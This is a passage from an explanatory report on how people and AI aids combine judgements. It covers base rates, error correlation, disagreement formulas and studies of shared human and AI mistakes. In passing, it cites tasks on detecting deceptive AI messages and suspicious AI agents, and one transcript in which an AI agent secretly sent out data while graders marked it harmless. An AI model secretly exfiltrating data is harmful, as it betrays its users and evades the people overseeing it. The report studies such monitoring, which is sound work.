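That is some evidence that a skewed aid can weaken a person's sense of what is rare. But the study was small, and the researchers added the analysis of change over time after registering their plan. The symptom lists also came from a test set with about equal numbers of the three diseases, so the base rates in the experiment did not match those in the instructions. A participant who trusted the instructions would have been wrong about many of the dengue cases.

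If base-rate neglect were the main cause of over-reliance, people would follow the aid's alarms too readily and its all-clears too little. In the example, a user who assumed a 50% base rate would expect an all-clear they disagreed with to be wrong 64% of the time, when it is wrong 1.8% of the time. The two radiologists in the Swedish study did the opposite when they read the scans again with the program's answers in view, changing from suspicious to clear 168 times and from clear to suspicious six times. The woman had cancer in 57 of those 168 cases. With the program's help, the radiologists' final decisions caught 75% of the cancers, down from 81%, and cleared 86% of the healthy women, up from 67%.

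Here the mismatch between test and routine use was reversed. The program's cut-off had been set for ordinary screening, where an all-clear is nearly always right, but the radiologists were using it on a set in which half the women had cancer. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that readers drift towards the program's balance of misses and false alarms, which would explain the change without assuming that they neglected base rates.

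*The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024), a British laboratory study, found that people relied on an aid both when it raised an alarm and when it didn't. In the study, 152 people, none of them radiologists, looked for cancers in 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained one. A simulated aid flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 normal scans with a message, so only 18% of its alarms were right. People raised more false alarms on scans with the message and, in most versions of the experiment, missed more cancers on scans without it. They relied on the aid more when it also gave explicit all-clears.

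Patterson and Kunar call this over-reliance, but Bayes' rule requires some of it. The message doubled the odds of cancer and its absence halved them, so a perfect reasoner who found a scan ambiguous would also have been more willing to report a cancer when the message appeared. Such a reader would raise more false alarms on scans with the message and miss more cancers on scans without it. The study did not compare the size of people's shift with the size that the aid's record justifies, so it does not show that they relied on the aid too much. Whatever the right amount of reliance is, a similar earlier experiment points to a simple improvement. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) found that people missed fewer cancers, and raised no more false alarms, if they searched the scan themselves before the aid's marks appeared.

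Shavit argues that people can also neglect a second base rate, how often the signal itself occurs. Psychologists have known since about 1980 that people tend to judge a frequent signal a better predictor than a rare one, even when the two are equally good. Shavit treats this as the counterpart of ordinary base-rate neglect and proposes an experiment to separate the two, which nobody has yet run. The worked example shows how the error could affect a person's view of an aid. In 100,000 cases, the aid alone finds the condition in 180 and the person alone in 80. Anyone who remembered only these successes might conclude that the aid's lone alarms deserve more than twice as much trust. But the aid also raises more than twice as many lone alarms, 9,585 against 4,535, and a lone alarm from either is right less than 2% of the time.

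## What changes when both tend to be wrong on the same cases?

A blurred scan is hard for a radiologist to read, and probably for an AI program too. If both struggle with blurred scans, their mistakes will coincide more often than they would by chance, even though neither has become less accurate overall. Amin and colleagues point out that the calculation therefore needs another quantity to describe the dependence between their mistakes.

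The error covariance, c, is the share of cases on which the person and the aid are both wrong, minus the share on which both would be wrong if their mistakes were independent. When the person is right on 80% of cases and the aid on 90%, independent mistakes would coincide on 2% of cases. If they actually coincide on 6%, c is 0.04.

The four extra points have to come from the other outcomes, because the person is still wrong on 20% of cases and the aid on 10%. If more of the person's mistakes are shared, fewer are left over for the person to make alone, and the same goes for the aid. The share on which both are right rises by the same four points, so that the total stays at 100%:

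| | Aid right | Aid wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | p_H p_A + c | p_H(1 − p_A) − c | p_H |
| Person wrong | p_A(1 − p_H) − c | (1 − p_H)(1 − p_A) + c | 1 − p_H |
| Total | p_A | 1 − p_A | 1 |

With c = 0.04, the four counts in 1,000 cases change from 720, 80, 180 and 20 to 760, 40, 140 and 60.

It is hard to tell whether a covariance of 0.04 is large or small, so statisticians usually rescale it to the error correlation, φ, by dividing c by the square root of p_H(1 − p_H)p_A(1 − p_A). For this pair the divisor is 0.12, so c = 0.04 means φ = 0.33. φ cannot exceed 1, and it can reach 1 only if the two accuracies are equal. Here the person makes twice as many mistakes as the aid, so the aid must be right on at least half of the cases the person gets wrong, which limits c to 0.08 and φ to 0.67.

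### A formula that doesn't need independence

In the table, the share of cases in which only the person is right minus the share in which only the aid is right equals p_H − p_A, because the two c's cancel. Counting gives the same result. Each one's right answers are the cases both get right plus the cases only that one gets right. The cases both get right add equally to the two totals, so any difference in accuracy comes from the cases only one gets right.

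On a yes/no question the two shares also add up to the disagreement rate, d. Knowing their sum and their difference is enough to find both, and the share in which only the person is right is (d + p_H − p_A)/2. Dividing it by d gives

P(aid wrong | disagreement) = 1/2 + (p_H − p_A) / (2d)

This holds however the mistakes are related. The formula for independent mistakes is the special case in which d has the value independence predicts. Measuring d only requires comparing the two sets of answers, without knowing which are correct. Someone with reliable figures for both accuracies and a log of both parties' answers therefore doesn't need to assume independence.

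In the heartbeat study, the aid was wrong in 32% of disagreements, but the formula for independent mistakes gave 38%. With the actual disagreement rate of 30% as d, the new formula gives 32%.

The sign of p_H − p_A decides which side of one half the answer falls on, so when the track records are all there is to go on, correlation never changes which party is more likely to be right on a yes/no question. Correlated errors lower the disagreement rate, which moves the answer further from one half, in favour of the party with the better record.

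The formula can also be used to check its inputs. A person who is right 80% of the time and an aid that is right 90% of the time must disagree in at least 10% of cases, the difference between their accuracies, and at most 30%, which happens if they are never wrong on the same case. If their log shows disagreements in 35% of cases, at least one of the accuracies is wrong for the cases they are now judging, most likely because it was measured on a different mix of cases.

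### From weak to strong correlation

The next table keeps the accuracies at 80% and 90% and increases c from zero to its maximum.

| c | φ | They disagree in | Aid wrong when they disagree | Likelihood ratio of a disagreement | Share of the aid's mistakes that the person contradicts | Aid wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 26% | 30.8% | 4 | 80% | 2.7% |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 18% | 22.2% | 2.6 | 40% | 7.3% |
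| 0.0675 | 0.56 | 12.5% | 10% | 1 | 12.5% | 10% |
| 0.08 | 0.67 | 10% | 0% | 0 | 0% | 11.1% |

The aid is wrong on 10% of all cases, so a disagreement is evidence against it only where the fourth column is above 10%, which is true when φ is below 0.56. Within that range, the larger φ is, the less a disagreement raises the chance that the aid is wrong.

At φ = 0.56, the aid's chance of being wrong is 10% whether or not the person disagrees with it, because the person contradicts it in 12.5% of the cases where it is wrong and in 12.5% of the cases where it is right. Disagreement does raise the person's chance of being wrong, from 20% to 90%.

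Above a correlation of 0.56, a disagreement makes the aid less likely to be wrong than usual. The clearest case is the maximum correlation, where the person makes every mistake the aid makes and an equal number of others. A trainee taught by a specialist might pick up all of the specialist's misconceptions and add some mistakes of their own. If so, the trainee is wrong whenever the two disagree. When they agree, they may share a misconception, so the specialist is slightly more likely to be wrong than usual, at 11.1% rather than 10%.

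The correlation at which a disagreement stops being evidence against the aid depends on the accuracies. In terms of c it is

p_A(1 − p_A)(2p_H − 1) / (2p_A − 1)

which gives 0.0675 for this pair. For a person who is right 70% of the time and an aid that is right 95% of the time, the formula gives c = 0.021, or a φ of only 0.21. For someone who is right half the time it gives zero, so any positive correlation at all makes that person's disagreement a small point in the aid's favour. The turning point lies within the range that c can actually take only if the aid is more accurate than the person.

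### Is a disagreement less informative when mistakes are correlated?

A second opinion is worth less in several respects if it comes from someone who makes the same mistakes. Provided each party is right more than half the time, a higher correlation always makes disagreements rarer, and they expose fewer of the aid's mistakes. At c = 0.04, the person contradicts the aid on 40 of its 100 mistakes per 1,000 cases, down from 80. Agreement is also less reassuring, because the chance that an agreed answer is wrong rises from 2.7% to 7.3%.

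These losses limit what any further checking of disagreements can achieve. If the mistakes were independent, a referee who always picked the right answer when the person and the aid disagreed would bring the final decisions to 98% accuracy, eight points better than the aid alone. The referee would reach 94% at c = 0.04 and only 91.25% at c = 0.0675. Each correction would also take more work. The referee would look at 3.25 disagreements for each of the aid's mistakes they corrected if the errors were independent, 4.5 at c = 0.04 and 10 at c = 0.0675.

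But for the question of whether the aid is wrong in a given disagreement, the claim holds only for some pairs:

| Person's accuracy | Aid's accuracy | Aid wrong when they disagree, c = 0 | Aid wrong when they disagree, c = 0.04 | Likelihood ratio, c = 0 | Likelihood ratio, c = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 30.8% | 22.2% | 4 | 2.6 |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% | 9 | 9 |
| 90% | 80% | 69.2% | 77.8% | 9 | 14 |

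The likelihood ratio falls if the aid is more accurate, rises if the person is more accurate, and stays the same if they are equally accurate. This is because each additional shared mistake removes one case where only the person is right and one where only the aid is right. In the first row, the numbers of these cases per 1,000 fall from 80 and 180 to 40 and 140. Subtracting the same amount from both moves their ratio further from 1, unless they were equal to begin with.

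The difference between a good judge and a mediocre one therefore still matters when their errors are correlated. If a doctor who is right 90% of the time contradicts an aid that is right 80% of the time, the contradiction counts for more against the aid if the two usually make the same mistakes, because the aid then shares most of the doctor's mistakes and few of them lead to a disagreement. Discounting the disagreement just because the two are correlated would be an error in this case. If the aid is the more accurate of the two, correlation makes a disagreement weaker evidence that the aid is wrong and stronger evidence that the person is.

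Correlation also weakens the case for a second human opinion. If two independent people, each right 80% of the time, both contradict an aid that is right 90% of the time, the aid is 64% likely to be wrong. If the second person always gives the same answer as the first, the second answer adds no evidence and the figure stays at 30.8%. Counting the two answers as independent is an example of correlation neglect, which means ignoring the errors that sources share.

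### How hard cases produce correlation

A person and an aid can make correlated mistakes even if neither influences the other and they learned from different material, as long as some cases are harder for both.

Suppose 80% of cases are easy, and on these the person is right 90% of the time and the aid 98% of the time. On the hard 20%, the person is right 40% of the time and the aid 58% of the time. The averages are still 80% and 90%. Suppose also that, within each group, the mistakes are independent. In 10,000 cases the outcomes are:

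| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 7,056 | 464 | 7,520 |
| Only the person right | 144 | 336 | 480 |
| Only the aid right | 784 | 696 | 1,480 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 504 | 520 |
| Total | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

Both are wrong on 5.2% of cases instead of the 2% that independence would give, so c is 0.032 and φ is 0.27. The aid is wrong in 480 of the 1,960 disagreements, or 24.5%.

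The same covariance can be calculated by multiplying the share of easy cases, the share of hard cases, the person's drop in accuracy from easy to hard cases, and the aid's drop, which gives 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.032. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2017) derives this kind of expression for two medical tests whose sensitivity depends on an unrecorded patient characteristic. Because the two drops are multiplied, a characteristic that affects only one party produces no correlation, and one that strongly affects both produces the most.

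If case difficulty has only a moderate effect on accuracy, the chance that the aid is wrong in a disagreement barely changes. Suppose the person's accuracy fell from 85% on easy cases to 60% on hard ones, and the aid's from 92% to 82%. The averages would again be 80% and 90%, but c would be only 0.004, and the aid would be wrong in 30.2% of disagreements, compared with 30.8% if their errors were independent. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* similarly reports that, in simulations, statistical models that ignored the dependence were generally only slightly off when the hidden characteristic had a moderate effect.

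A disagreement is also a sign that the case is hard. Hard cases make up 20% of all cases but 53% of disagreements (1,032 of 1,960). Most of what we learn about the aid from a disagreement comes from this. Someone who knew only that a case had a 53% chance of being hard, and not what the person had answered, would put the aid's chance of being wrong at about 23%. Learning that the person disagreed with the aid raises this only to 24.5%.

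A disagreement raises the aid's chance of being wrong from 2% to 15.5% on easy cases, but lowers it from 42% to 32.6% on hard cases, because the person is wrong more often than right on those. Someone who can tell easy cases from hard ones should therefore use a separate track record for each, and then the formula for independent mistakes works again.

Agreement between the person and the AI is much less reliable on hard cases. Of the 520 cases in which both are wrong, 504 are hard. When the two agree on a hard case, their shared answer is wrong 52% of the time, compared with about once in 440 times on an easy case. The overall error rate when they agree, 6.5%, is therefore far too low for hard cases and far too high for easy ones.

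Real cases rarely fall into two groups. In *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, Dendukuri and Joseph (2001) instead use a continuous scale called intensity, which they compare to the severity of an illness. In their example, a technician examines stool under a microscope for a parasite. The technician is more likely to see one if the patient is heavily infected, because the sample contains more parasites. If severity also makes a second test more sensitive, the two tests will tend to catch and miss the same patients. In their model, the two results are independent given whether the patient is infected and how intense the infection is, just as they are within the easy and hard groups.

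*Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers* (Kelly, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to people and AI systems together. Its model gives each human expert and each classifier a hidden set of scores for the possible answers on a case, and estimates from past cases how these scores vary together. It then uses the AI's answer and a few experts' votes to predict how the remaining experts would vote. In tests on medical images and other tasks, this method needed fewer expert votes than the methods it was compared with. However, the model takes the experts' majority as the correct answer, so it can show that an AI system and a group of doctors usually agree, but not that they are wrong on the same cases.

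### Separate correlations for cases with and without the condition

When the condition is rare, one covariance for all cases isn't enough, for the same reason that one accuracy isn't enough. A person and an aid may miss the same small tumours and yet raise false alarms over quite different healthy scans. The literature on diagnostic tests therefore uses two covariances. Write c_s for the covariance among cases with the condition and c_t for the covariance among cases without it. Dendukuri and Joseph credit the basic formulas to a 1985 article by Vacek. The probability that the condition is present when only the aid flags a case becomes

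P(condition | aid yes, person no) = π[s_A(1 − s_H) − c_s] / {π[s_A(1 − s_H) − c_s] + (1 − π)[(1 − t_A)t_H − c_t]}

and when only the person flags it,

P(condition | aid no, person yes) = π[(1 − s_A)s_H − c_s] / {π[(1 − s_A)s_H − c_s] + (1 − π)[t_A(1 − t_H) − c_t]}

Take the aid with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the person with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and a base rate of 1%. Set c_s to 0.04 and c_t to 0.02, which are correlations of 0.33 and 0.31. Among 100,000 cases, the shares with the condition compare like this:

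| | Condition present | Condition absent | Share with the condition | Share if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag the case | 760 | 2,475 | 23.5% | 59.3% |
| Only the aid flags it | 140 | 7,425 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Only the person flags it | 40 | 2,475 | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| Both clear it | 60 | 86,625 | 0.07% | 0.02% |

The correlation hardly affects the disagreements, but it has a large effect on the cases where the two agree. A joint alarm is right less than one time in four, down from three in five, and both miss the condition in 60 cases, up from 20.

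The chance that a lone alarm is right barely changes because c_s and c_t have opposite effects. Shared misses and shared catches (c_s) reduce the number of true cases that only one party finds, which makes a lone alarm less credible. Shared false alarms (c_t) reduce the number of lone alarms that are false, which makes a lone alarm more credible. With c_s alone, the aid's lone alarms would be right 1.5% of the time, and with c_t alone, 2.4%. The two effects roughly cancel in this example, but they need not in others. If a person and an aid both react to the same harmless shadows but find different tumours, a lone alarm from either deserves somewhat more credit.

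*Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases* (Stryhn, Lind and colleagues, 2000) describes how the two covariances affect pairs of tests for infections in pigs and cattle. If a vet treats an animal as infected when either test is positive, dependence among infected animals makes the pair less sensitive than the separate figures suggest. If the vet requires both to be positive, dependence among healthy animals makes the pair less specific. In the example above, a clinic that followed up every alarm from the person or the AI would catch 940 of the 1,000 cases with the condition instead of 980. A clinic that acted only on joint alarms would have 2,475 false alarms instead of 495. Its total mistakes would rise from 775 to 2,715 in 100,000 cases, still about half the 5,150 that the person alone would make.

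Dependence also makes each party worse at catching the other's misses. According to *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, positive dependence raises the second test's sensitivity among people who tested positive on the first and lowers it among people who tested negative. Among cases with the condition in the example, the person catches 84% of those the aid flagged but only 40% of those it missed. The person's overall sensitivity of 80% therefore badly overstates the share of the aid's misses that the person will find.

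Ling, Pai and colleagues (2014), in *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test*, measured the added value of a second test as the amount it raises the estimated probability of disease among people who have it, plus the amount it lowers that probability among people who don't. In simulations of two equally good tests, the second added 17 points if the tests were independent and 7 if they were moderately dependent. When the second test was better and the two were dependent, the true gain was 24 points, but a model that assumed independence estimated 41.

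Ling and colleagues also tried a second test that was worthless on its own, coming back positive for 70% of people whether they were ill or not. It still added about 2 points when its results were correlated with those of the first test, because they then gave some information about when the first test was wrong. A person who is right half the time can help in the same way. If the person's mistakes have a covariance of 0.02 with those of an aid that is right 90% of the time, the aid is wrong in 6.5% of their disagreements, compared with 10% if their mistakes were independent.

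### When the two go wrong on different cases

The correlation can also be negative. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* defines negative dependence as weaker agreement between two tests than expected from their accuracies. This happens with a person and an aid if one is good at the cases the other often gets wrong. Suppose the aid is again right on 98% of one group and 58% of a smaller group, but the person is right on 75% of the first group and on every case in the second. The person's overall accuracy is still 80% and the aid's is still 90%, but c is −0.016.

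When both parties are usually right, their mistakes can be only slightly negatively correlated. In this example, c can't go below −0.02, because at that value the person and the aid are never both wrong. A c of −0.02 would still help. They would disagree in 30% of cases, the person would contradict every mistake the aid made, and any answer they agreed on would be right. The aid would be wrong in a third of the disagreements, compared with 30.8% if their mistakes were independent, so a disagreement would be only slightly more likely to be the aid's mistake.

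Dendukuri and Joseph considered only positive covariances because these are the most common in practice for diagnostic tests, and noted that analogous results hold for negative ones. A developer who wants to make an aid more useful would try to lower c, for example by training the aid on cases that people get wrong. If that training makes the aid less accurate, the formula with d still applies, using the new accuracy and disagreement rate.

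### What the disagreement rate shows when nobody knows the truth

Many workplaces log disagreements but don't record who was right. On yes/no questions, the disagreement rate still limits what the two error rates can be. One party is wrong in every disagreement, so the error rates must add up to at least the disagreement rate. They also can't differ by more than the disagreement rate, because whenever the two parties agree, they are either both right or both wrong. If a person and an aid disagree in 26% of cases, their average error rate is at least 13%, and neither can be more than 26 points more accurate than the other.

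These limits are wide. If a reliable record shows that the person is wrong in 20% of cases, and the log shows disagreements in 18%, the aid's error rate could be anywhere from 2% to 38%. But the two must be making some of the same mistakes. A perfect aid would disagree with this person in exactly 20% of cases, and an imperfect aid whose errors were independent of the person's would disagree in more.

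Assuming independence narrows the limits, but it can make the pair look more accurate than they are, because it treats agreement that comes from shared error as a sign of accuracy. Someone who saw disagreement in 18% of cases and assumed two equally accurate, independent judges would conclude that each was right 90% of the time. But a person who is right 80% of the time and an aid that is right 90% of the time, with c = 0.04, would also disagree in 18% of cases.

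Scoring an aid against a person's answers, as happens when human labels serve as the answer key, has a similar flaw. An aid that is right 90% of the time and independent of an 80% person will match that person's answers in 74% of cases. An aid that is right only 80% of the time but has a covariance of 0.12 with the person will match them in 92%. The less accurate aid scores much higher because it often makes the same mistakes as the person. Statistical methods can correct scores for an imperfect answer key, but many of them assume that the aid's errors are independent of the key's. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* reports simulations of a test with 80% sensitivity and specificity, scored against a reference with 90% for both. When the two had a positive covariance of 0.05, all the correction methods in the comparison performed poorly.

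Dendukuri and Joseph give a real example of how little we can learn from two sets of answers alone. Doctors had tested 162 Cambodian refugees in Canada for *Strongyloides*, a parasitic worm, with a stool examination and a blood test. The stool examination was positive for 40 people and the blood test for 125. The tests disagreed on 89 people (55%), so their error rates must add up to at least 55%. The results fit a perfect stool examination and a perfect blood test equally well. If the stool examination made no mistakes, 25% of the refugees were infected and the blood test gave 87 false alarms. If the blood test made no mistakes, 77% were infected and the stool examination missed 87 of them. The results also fit everyone being infected and both tests missing many people.

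To choose between such possibilities, Dendukuri and Joseph asked specialists in tropical disease for plausible ranges for each test's sensitivity and specificity. The specialists thought that the stool examination missed more than half of infections but rarely gave false alarms. Using these ranges and assuming independence, Dendukuri and Joseph's best estimate was that 76% of the refugees were infected. When they allowed for positive covariances of unknown size, their two models gave 85% and 82%, with wider margins of error. At the largest possible covariances, the estimates were 91% and 95%. Allowing for dependence also lowered the estimated sensitivity of both tests, from 89% to about 80% for the blood test and from 31% to 27% for the stool examination.

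The person's and the aid's yes/no answers on one group of cases provide three independent counts, but there are seven unknowns: the base rate, two sensitivities, two specificities and two covariances. Any estimate therefore depends on what one assumes about four of them, however many cases one collects. Standard statistical methods need at least four tests on the same people to estimate dependence without outside information, and *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* explains that each covariance adds to what a study must collect, such as further tests or populations. A workplace with one person and one aid can more simply find out the true answer for a sample of cases that both have judged, including some on which they agreed. Checking only the disagreements would miss every shared mistake, because shared mistakes occur only where the two agree.

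## How often do people and AI systems make the same mistakes?

Researchers can count shared mistakes when a person and an AI aid have judged the same cases and the true answers are known. They have done this with photographs, factual questions, robot tasks and transcripts of AI agents. People and AI systems usually share more mistakes than they would if their errors were independent, and two AI systems usually share even more.

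### Measures of overlap

The error covariance c and the error correlation φ both start from the cases on which the two are wrong together. Shi and colleagues report c under the name excess joint error. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, start from the cases on which the two are either both right or both wrong. Call the share of such cases o, and call the share that independent judges with the same accuracies would reach e. Their measure, error consistency or κ, is

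κ = (o − e) / (1 − e), where e = p_H p_A + (1 − p_H)(1 − p_A)

For a person who is right 80% of the time and an aid that is right 90% of the time, e is 0.74. If c is 0.04, then o is 0.82 and κ is 0.08 / 0.26, or 0.31. This is close to φ, which is 0.33. Because o − e always equals 2c, κ and φ have the same sign. They are equal when the person and the aid are equally accurate.

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret κ as the share of cases in which one judge copies the other's result, assuming the two are equally accurate and answer independently on the rest. This reading fails when their accuracies differ, because the difference limits κ. If a person is right 80% of the time and an aid 90% of the time, κ can't be above 0.62, and if either never makes a mistake, κ is zero whatever the other does. A low κ between a mediocre judge and an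 excellent one may therefore reflect only the difference in their accuracy.

Conditional mutual information measures how much one party's answer reduces uncertainty about the other's for someone who knows the true answer. It is zero only if the two answers are conditionally independent. For the 80% person and the 90% aid with c = 0.04 on cases with and without the condition alike, it is about 0.06 bits, compared with 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether the aid is right. It works when there are many possible answers, but it doesn't show whether the two parties share more or fewer mistakes than they would by chance.

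### How many checked cases it takes

Shared mistakes are rare, so small samples contain few of them. If the 80% person and the 90% aid have a c of 0.04, 200 checked cases will contain about 12 shared mistakes, and the 95% interval for φ will run from roughly 0.16 to 0.50. With 1,000 cases, it will run from about 0.26 to 0.41. If both accuracies are known, the aid's chance of being wrong in a disagreement ranges from 27% to 14% across the wider interval and from 25% to 19% across the narrower one.

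Klein and colleagues found much the same in simulations of equally accurate judges with a true κ of 0.5. The interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 cases, and wider if the judges were almost always right or almost always wrong. They recommend calculating the interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples of the same size from the checked cases, with repeats allowed, and recalculating κ for each one. When they applied this to a well-known comparison of 52 image-recognition models with human observers, the gap between people and models was still clear, but many of the differences between models could have been due to chance.

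### People and AI systems on the same questions

Geirhos and colleagues compared ten people with 16 convolutional neural networks, the standard image-recognition programs of the time. Both sorted unusual pictures, such as line drawings and silhouettes, into 16 categories, and the people saw each picture for a fifth of a second. People tended to fail on the same pictures as each other, and the networks' errors overlapped even more. But the κ between a person and a network was close to zero on the line drawings and on pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, so it would have been reasonable to treat their errors on those pictures as independent. However, the pictures were deliberately artificial, and the networks are now old.

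Shi and colleagues' comparison of human majorities with Sonnet is much larger and more recent. It draws on 35,613 judgements from 416 raters, and its items come from eight datasets. The two accuracies, 62.5% for the humans and 65.3% for Sonnet, are enough to work out what independence would have produced:

| Outcome | Observed | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49.8% | 40.8% |
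| Only the humans right | 12.7% | 21.7% |
| Only Sonnet right | 15.5% | 24.5% |
| Both wrong | 22.0% | 13.0% |

People and Sonnet were wrong together nine percentage points more often than independence predicts (φ = 0.39). Shi and colleagues report a φ of 0.41 for the 3,163 items they kept for testing. But when exactly one side was right, Sonnet was wrong 45% of the time, nearly the 47% given by the formula for independent mistakes. Because the two accuracies are so close, the result would be near one half for any correlation.

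The correlation limits how much people could add. A referee who always picked the right side when only one was right would reach 78% accuracy, compared with 87% if the errors had been independent.

The overlap varied a great deal between tasks. These figures follow from the accuracies that Shi and colleagues give for the test items:

| Dataset | Question | Items | Humans right | Sonnet right | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent | φ |
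|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench | Should a household robot do this task? | 511 | 85% | 78% | 11.7% | 3.3% | 0.57 |
| CulturalBench | Which statements about a culture are true? | 1,227 | 71% | 73% | 16.3% | 7.9% | 0.42 |
| Liar's Bench | Is this AI message deceptive? | 371 | 47% | 47% | 38.5% | 28.4% | 0.41 |
| BBEH-Safety | Reasoning puzzles | 238 | 40% | 49% | 39.5% | 30.5% | 0.37 |
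| FACTS | Facts to look up online | 240 | 80% | 81% | 8.8% | 3.7% | 0.33 |
| Attune | Which of two replies did a user prefer? | 412 | 46% | 53% | 29.6% | 25.1% | 0.18 |
| SHADE-Arena | Is this AI agent acting suspiciously? | 106 | 61% | 69% | 15.1% | 12.1% | 0.13 |
| Diff-Aware | When do law or medicine treat groups differently? | 58 | 38% | 84% | 8.6% | 9.6% | −0.06 |

The last two rows have too few items to distinguish their φ from zero. A φ measured on one task is a poor predictor of φ on another, even for the same model and similar raters. Shi and colleagues left out tasks on which a screening model was right at least 70% of the time, so the table covers tasks that are hard for AI models.

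Shi and colleagues also looked for patterns in the disagreements, and some were strong enough to outweigh the overall track records. Each CulturalBench question offers several statements, usually with exactly one true. Among disagreements where exactly one side was right, the humans were right in 96 of 119 cases when Sonnet marked more than one statement as true, but Sonnet was right in 133 of 153 when it marked just one. With Gemini, a Google model, the humans were right in 187 of 224 cases when it marked more than one and in 12 of 129 when it marked just one. In the insider trading part of Liar's Bench, when only Sonnet called a message deceptive, it was wrong 31 times out of 35. They found these patterns by searching the data, so the patterns need to be tested on new items, but someone who knew them would do far better than someone who knew only that Sonnet is right on 65% of items.

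*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) paired members of the public with GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, on 952 items from existing tests of knowledge, long-document reading and deception detection. The model was right on 68.9% of items and the majority of human raters on 49.9%. The humans were right and the model wrong on only 8.9%, compared with the 15.5% expected if their errors were independent. If these accuracies and the 8.9% describe the same items, the correlation between human and model errors (φ) is about 0.29, and the model was wrong in 24% of the cases where exactly one side was right, compared with 31% under independence. The correlation matters more here than it did for Sonnet because the accuracies are far apart.

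The raters were not specialists, and some of the items were graduate-level science questions. Experts would be more accurate, and their mistakes might overlap differently with the model's.

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested 136 people and four AI models on 200 real photographs of the sort people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, and on 1,200 fakes that image generators had made to match them. The correlation between people being right and any one model being right was between 0.26 and 0.34. The majority of the models was wrong and the majority of people right on 18.8% of images, the reverse was true on 10.4%, and both majorities were wrong on 15.2%. If the two majorities' errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 9%.

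None of the four models called any of the 200 real photographs fake, whereas people wrongly rejected 36% of the real photographs they judged. If a model calls a photograph fake and a person thinks it is real, the model is very probably right, unless fakes are extremely rare. With only 200 real photographs tested, the models' false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, most of the photographs flagged for an insurer who receives one fake in a thousand would be real.

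### Two AI systems overlap more

Sonnet and Gemini had a φ of 0.60 on Shi and colleagues' test items. The four models in the photograph study had correlations of 0.66 to 0.84 with one another, although three different companies made them. All four missed the same 38.8% of the fakes. Tan and colleagues calculate that four independent detectors of the same average ability would all miss only 9.9%.

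*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two language models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It reports substantial overlap on two leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71, and more accurate models tend to overlap more. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) finds the same pattern in a legal test, where models that erred chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%.

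When two AI systems tend to make the same mistakes, the second one's agreement with the first is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a person who is right 80% of the time disagrees with an aid that is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The aid has a 31% chance of being wrong. If a second, equally accurate aid agrees with the first, that chance falls to under 5% if the two aids' errors are independent, but only to 23% if their errors have a correlation (φ) of 0.60.

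Humans can also be more useful than a more accurate AI for checking another AI's answers. Shi and colleagues found that the human majority corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, although the humans were slightly less accurate than Gemini overall.

### Where shared mistakes come from

People and AI systems make some of the same mistakes because some cases are hard for both. The covariance between Sonnet and the humans was about 0.092 across all the test items and averaged 0.075 within the eight separate datasets. So roughly a fifth of the overlap exists because some tasks are harder than others for both. Part of the remaining four-fifths presumably reflects differences in difficulty between items within each task.

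A person and an AI aid often work from the same evidence. If a transcript lacks the start of a conversation, both are more likely to be wrong on that case, so their errors are correlated even if each only guesses. The overlap is greater when the evidence is misleading, as with a convincing fake, because it points both to the same wrong answer, while two guesses will often differ.

An aid that learns from human labels can learn the labellers' mistakes, but only if those mistakes follow a pattern, such as doctors regularly overlooking one type of tumour. A program has little to learn from random slips. Even training on human labels does not guarantee much overlap. Geirhos and colleagues tested networks that had learned from photographs labelled by people, and found that their mistakes on line drawings coincided with those of human observers hardly more often than chance would produce.

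The mistakes people and models make also depend on what they notice. When Tan and colleagues asked for reasons, about one in five of the people's written reasons appealed to intuition or everyday experience, which the models almost never did. One fake photograph showed burnt toast with freshly diced tomatoes. All four models judged it to be real, citing its natural lighting and textures, but a participant rejected it because nobody would serve burnt food that way. With receipts, people called 51% of the real ones fake, often because of creases and warping, while the best model was right on 90% of all the receipts and lists it judged.

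Errors in the answer key can make independent mistakes look correlated. When the key is wrong on a yes/no question, two judges who both answered correctly are both marked wrong. If a person who is right 80% of the time and an aid that is right 90% of the time made independent mistakes, and the key were wrong on 5% of cases, the measured φ would be 0.16. Shi and colleagues accepted datasets whose keys were at least 90% accurate, and they describe a transcript that the key marked as harmless although the AI agent in it had secretly sent out data. But their correlation is too large for key errors to explain. At accuracies near 65%, a key with 10% errors would produce a φ of only about 0.05 on yes/no questions.

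Random slips by people reduce the proportion of mistakes they share with an AI aid. A tired rater's wrong click, for example, is unlikely to match a mistake by the aid. Such slips may partly explain why a person and an AI model share a smaller proportion of their mistakes than two AI models do.

### When the person sees the aid's answer first

All these figures describe people who answered alone. Once people see the aid's answer, they may adopt its mistakes, and the overlap grows.

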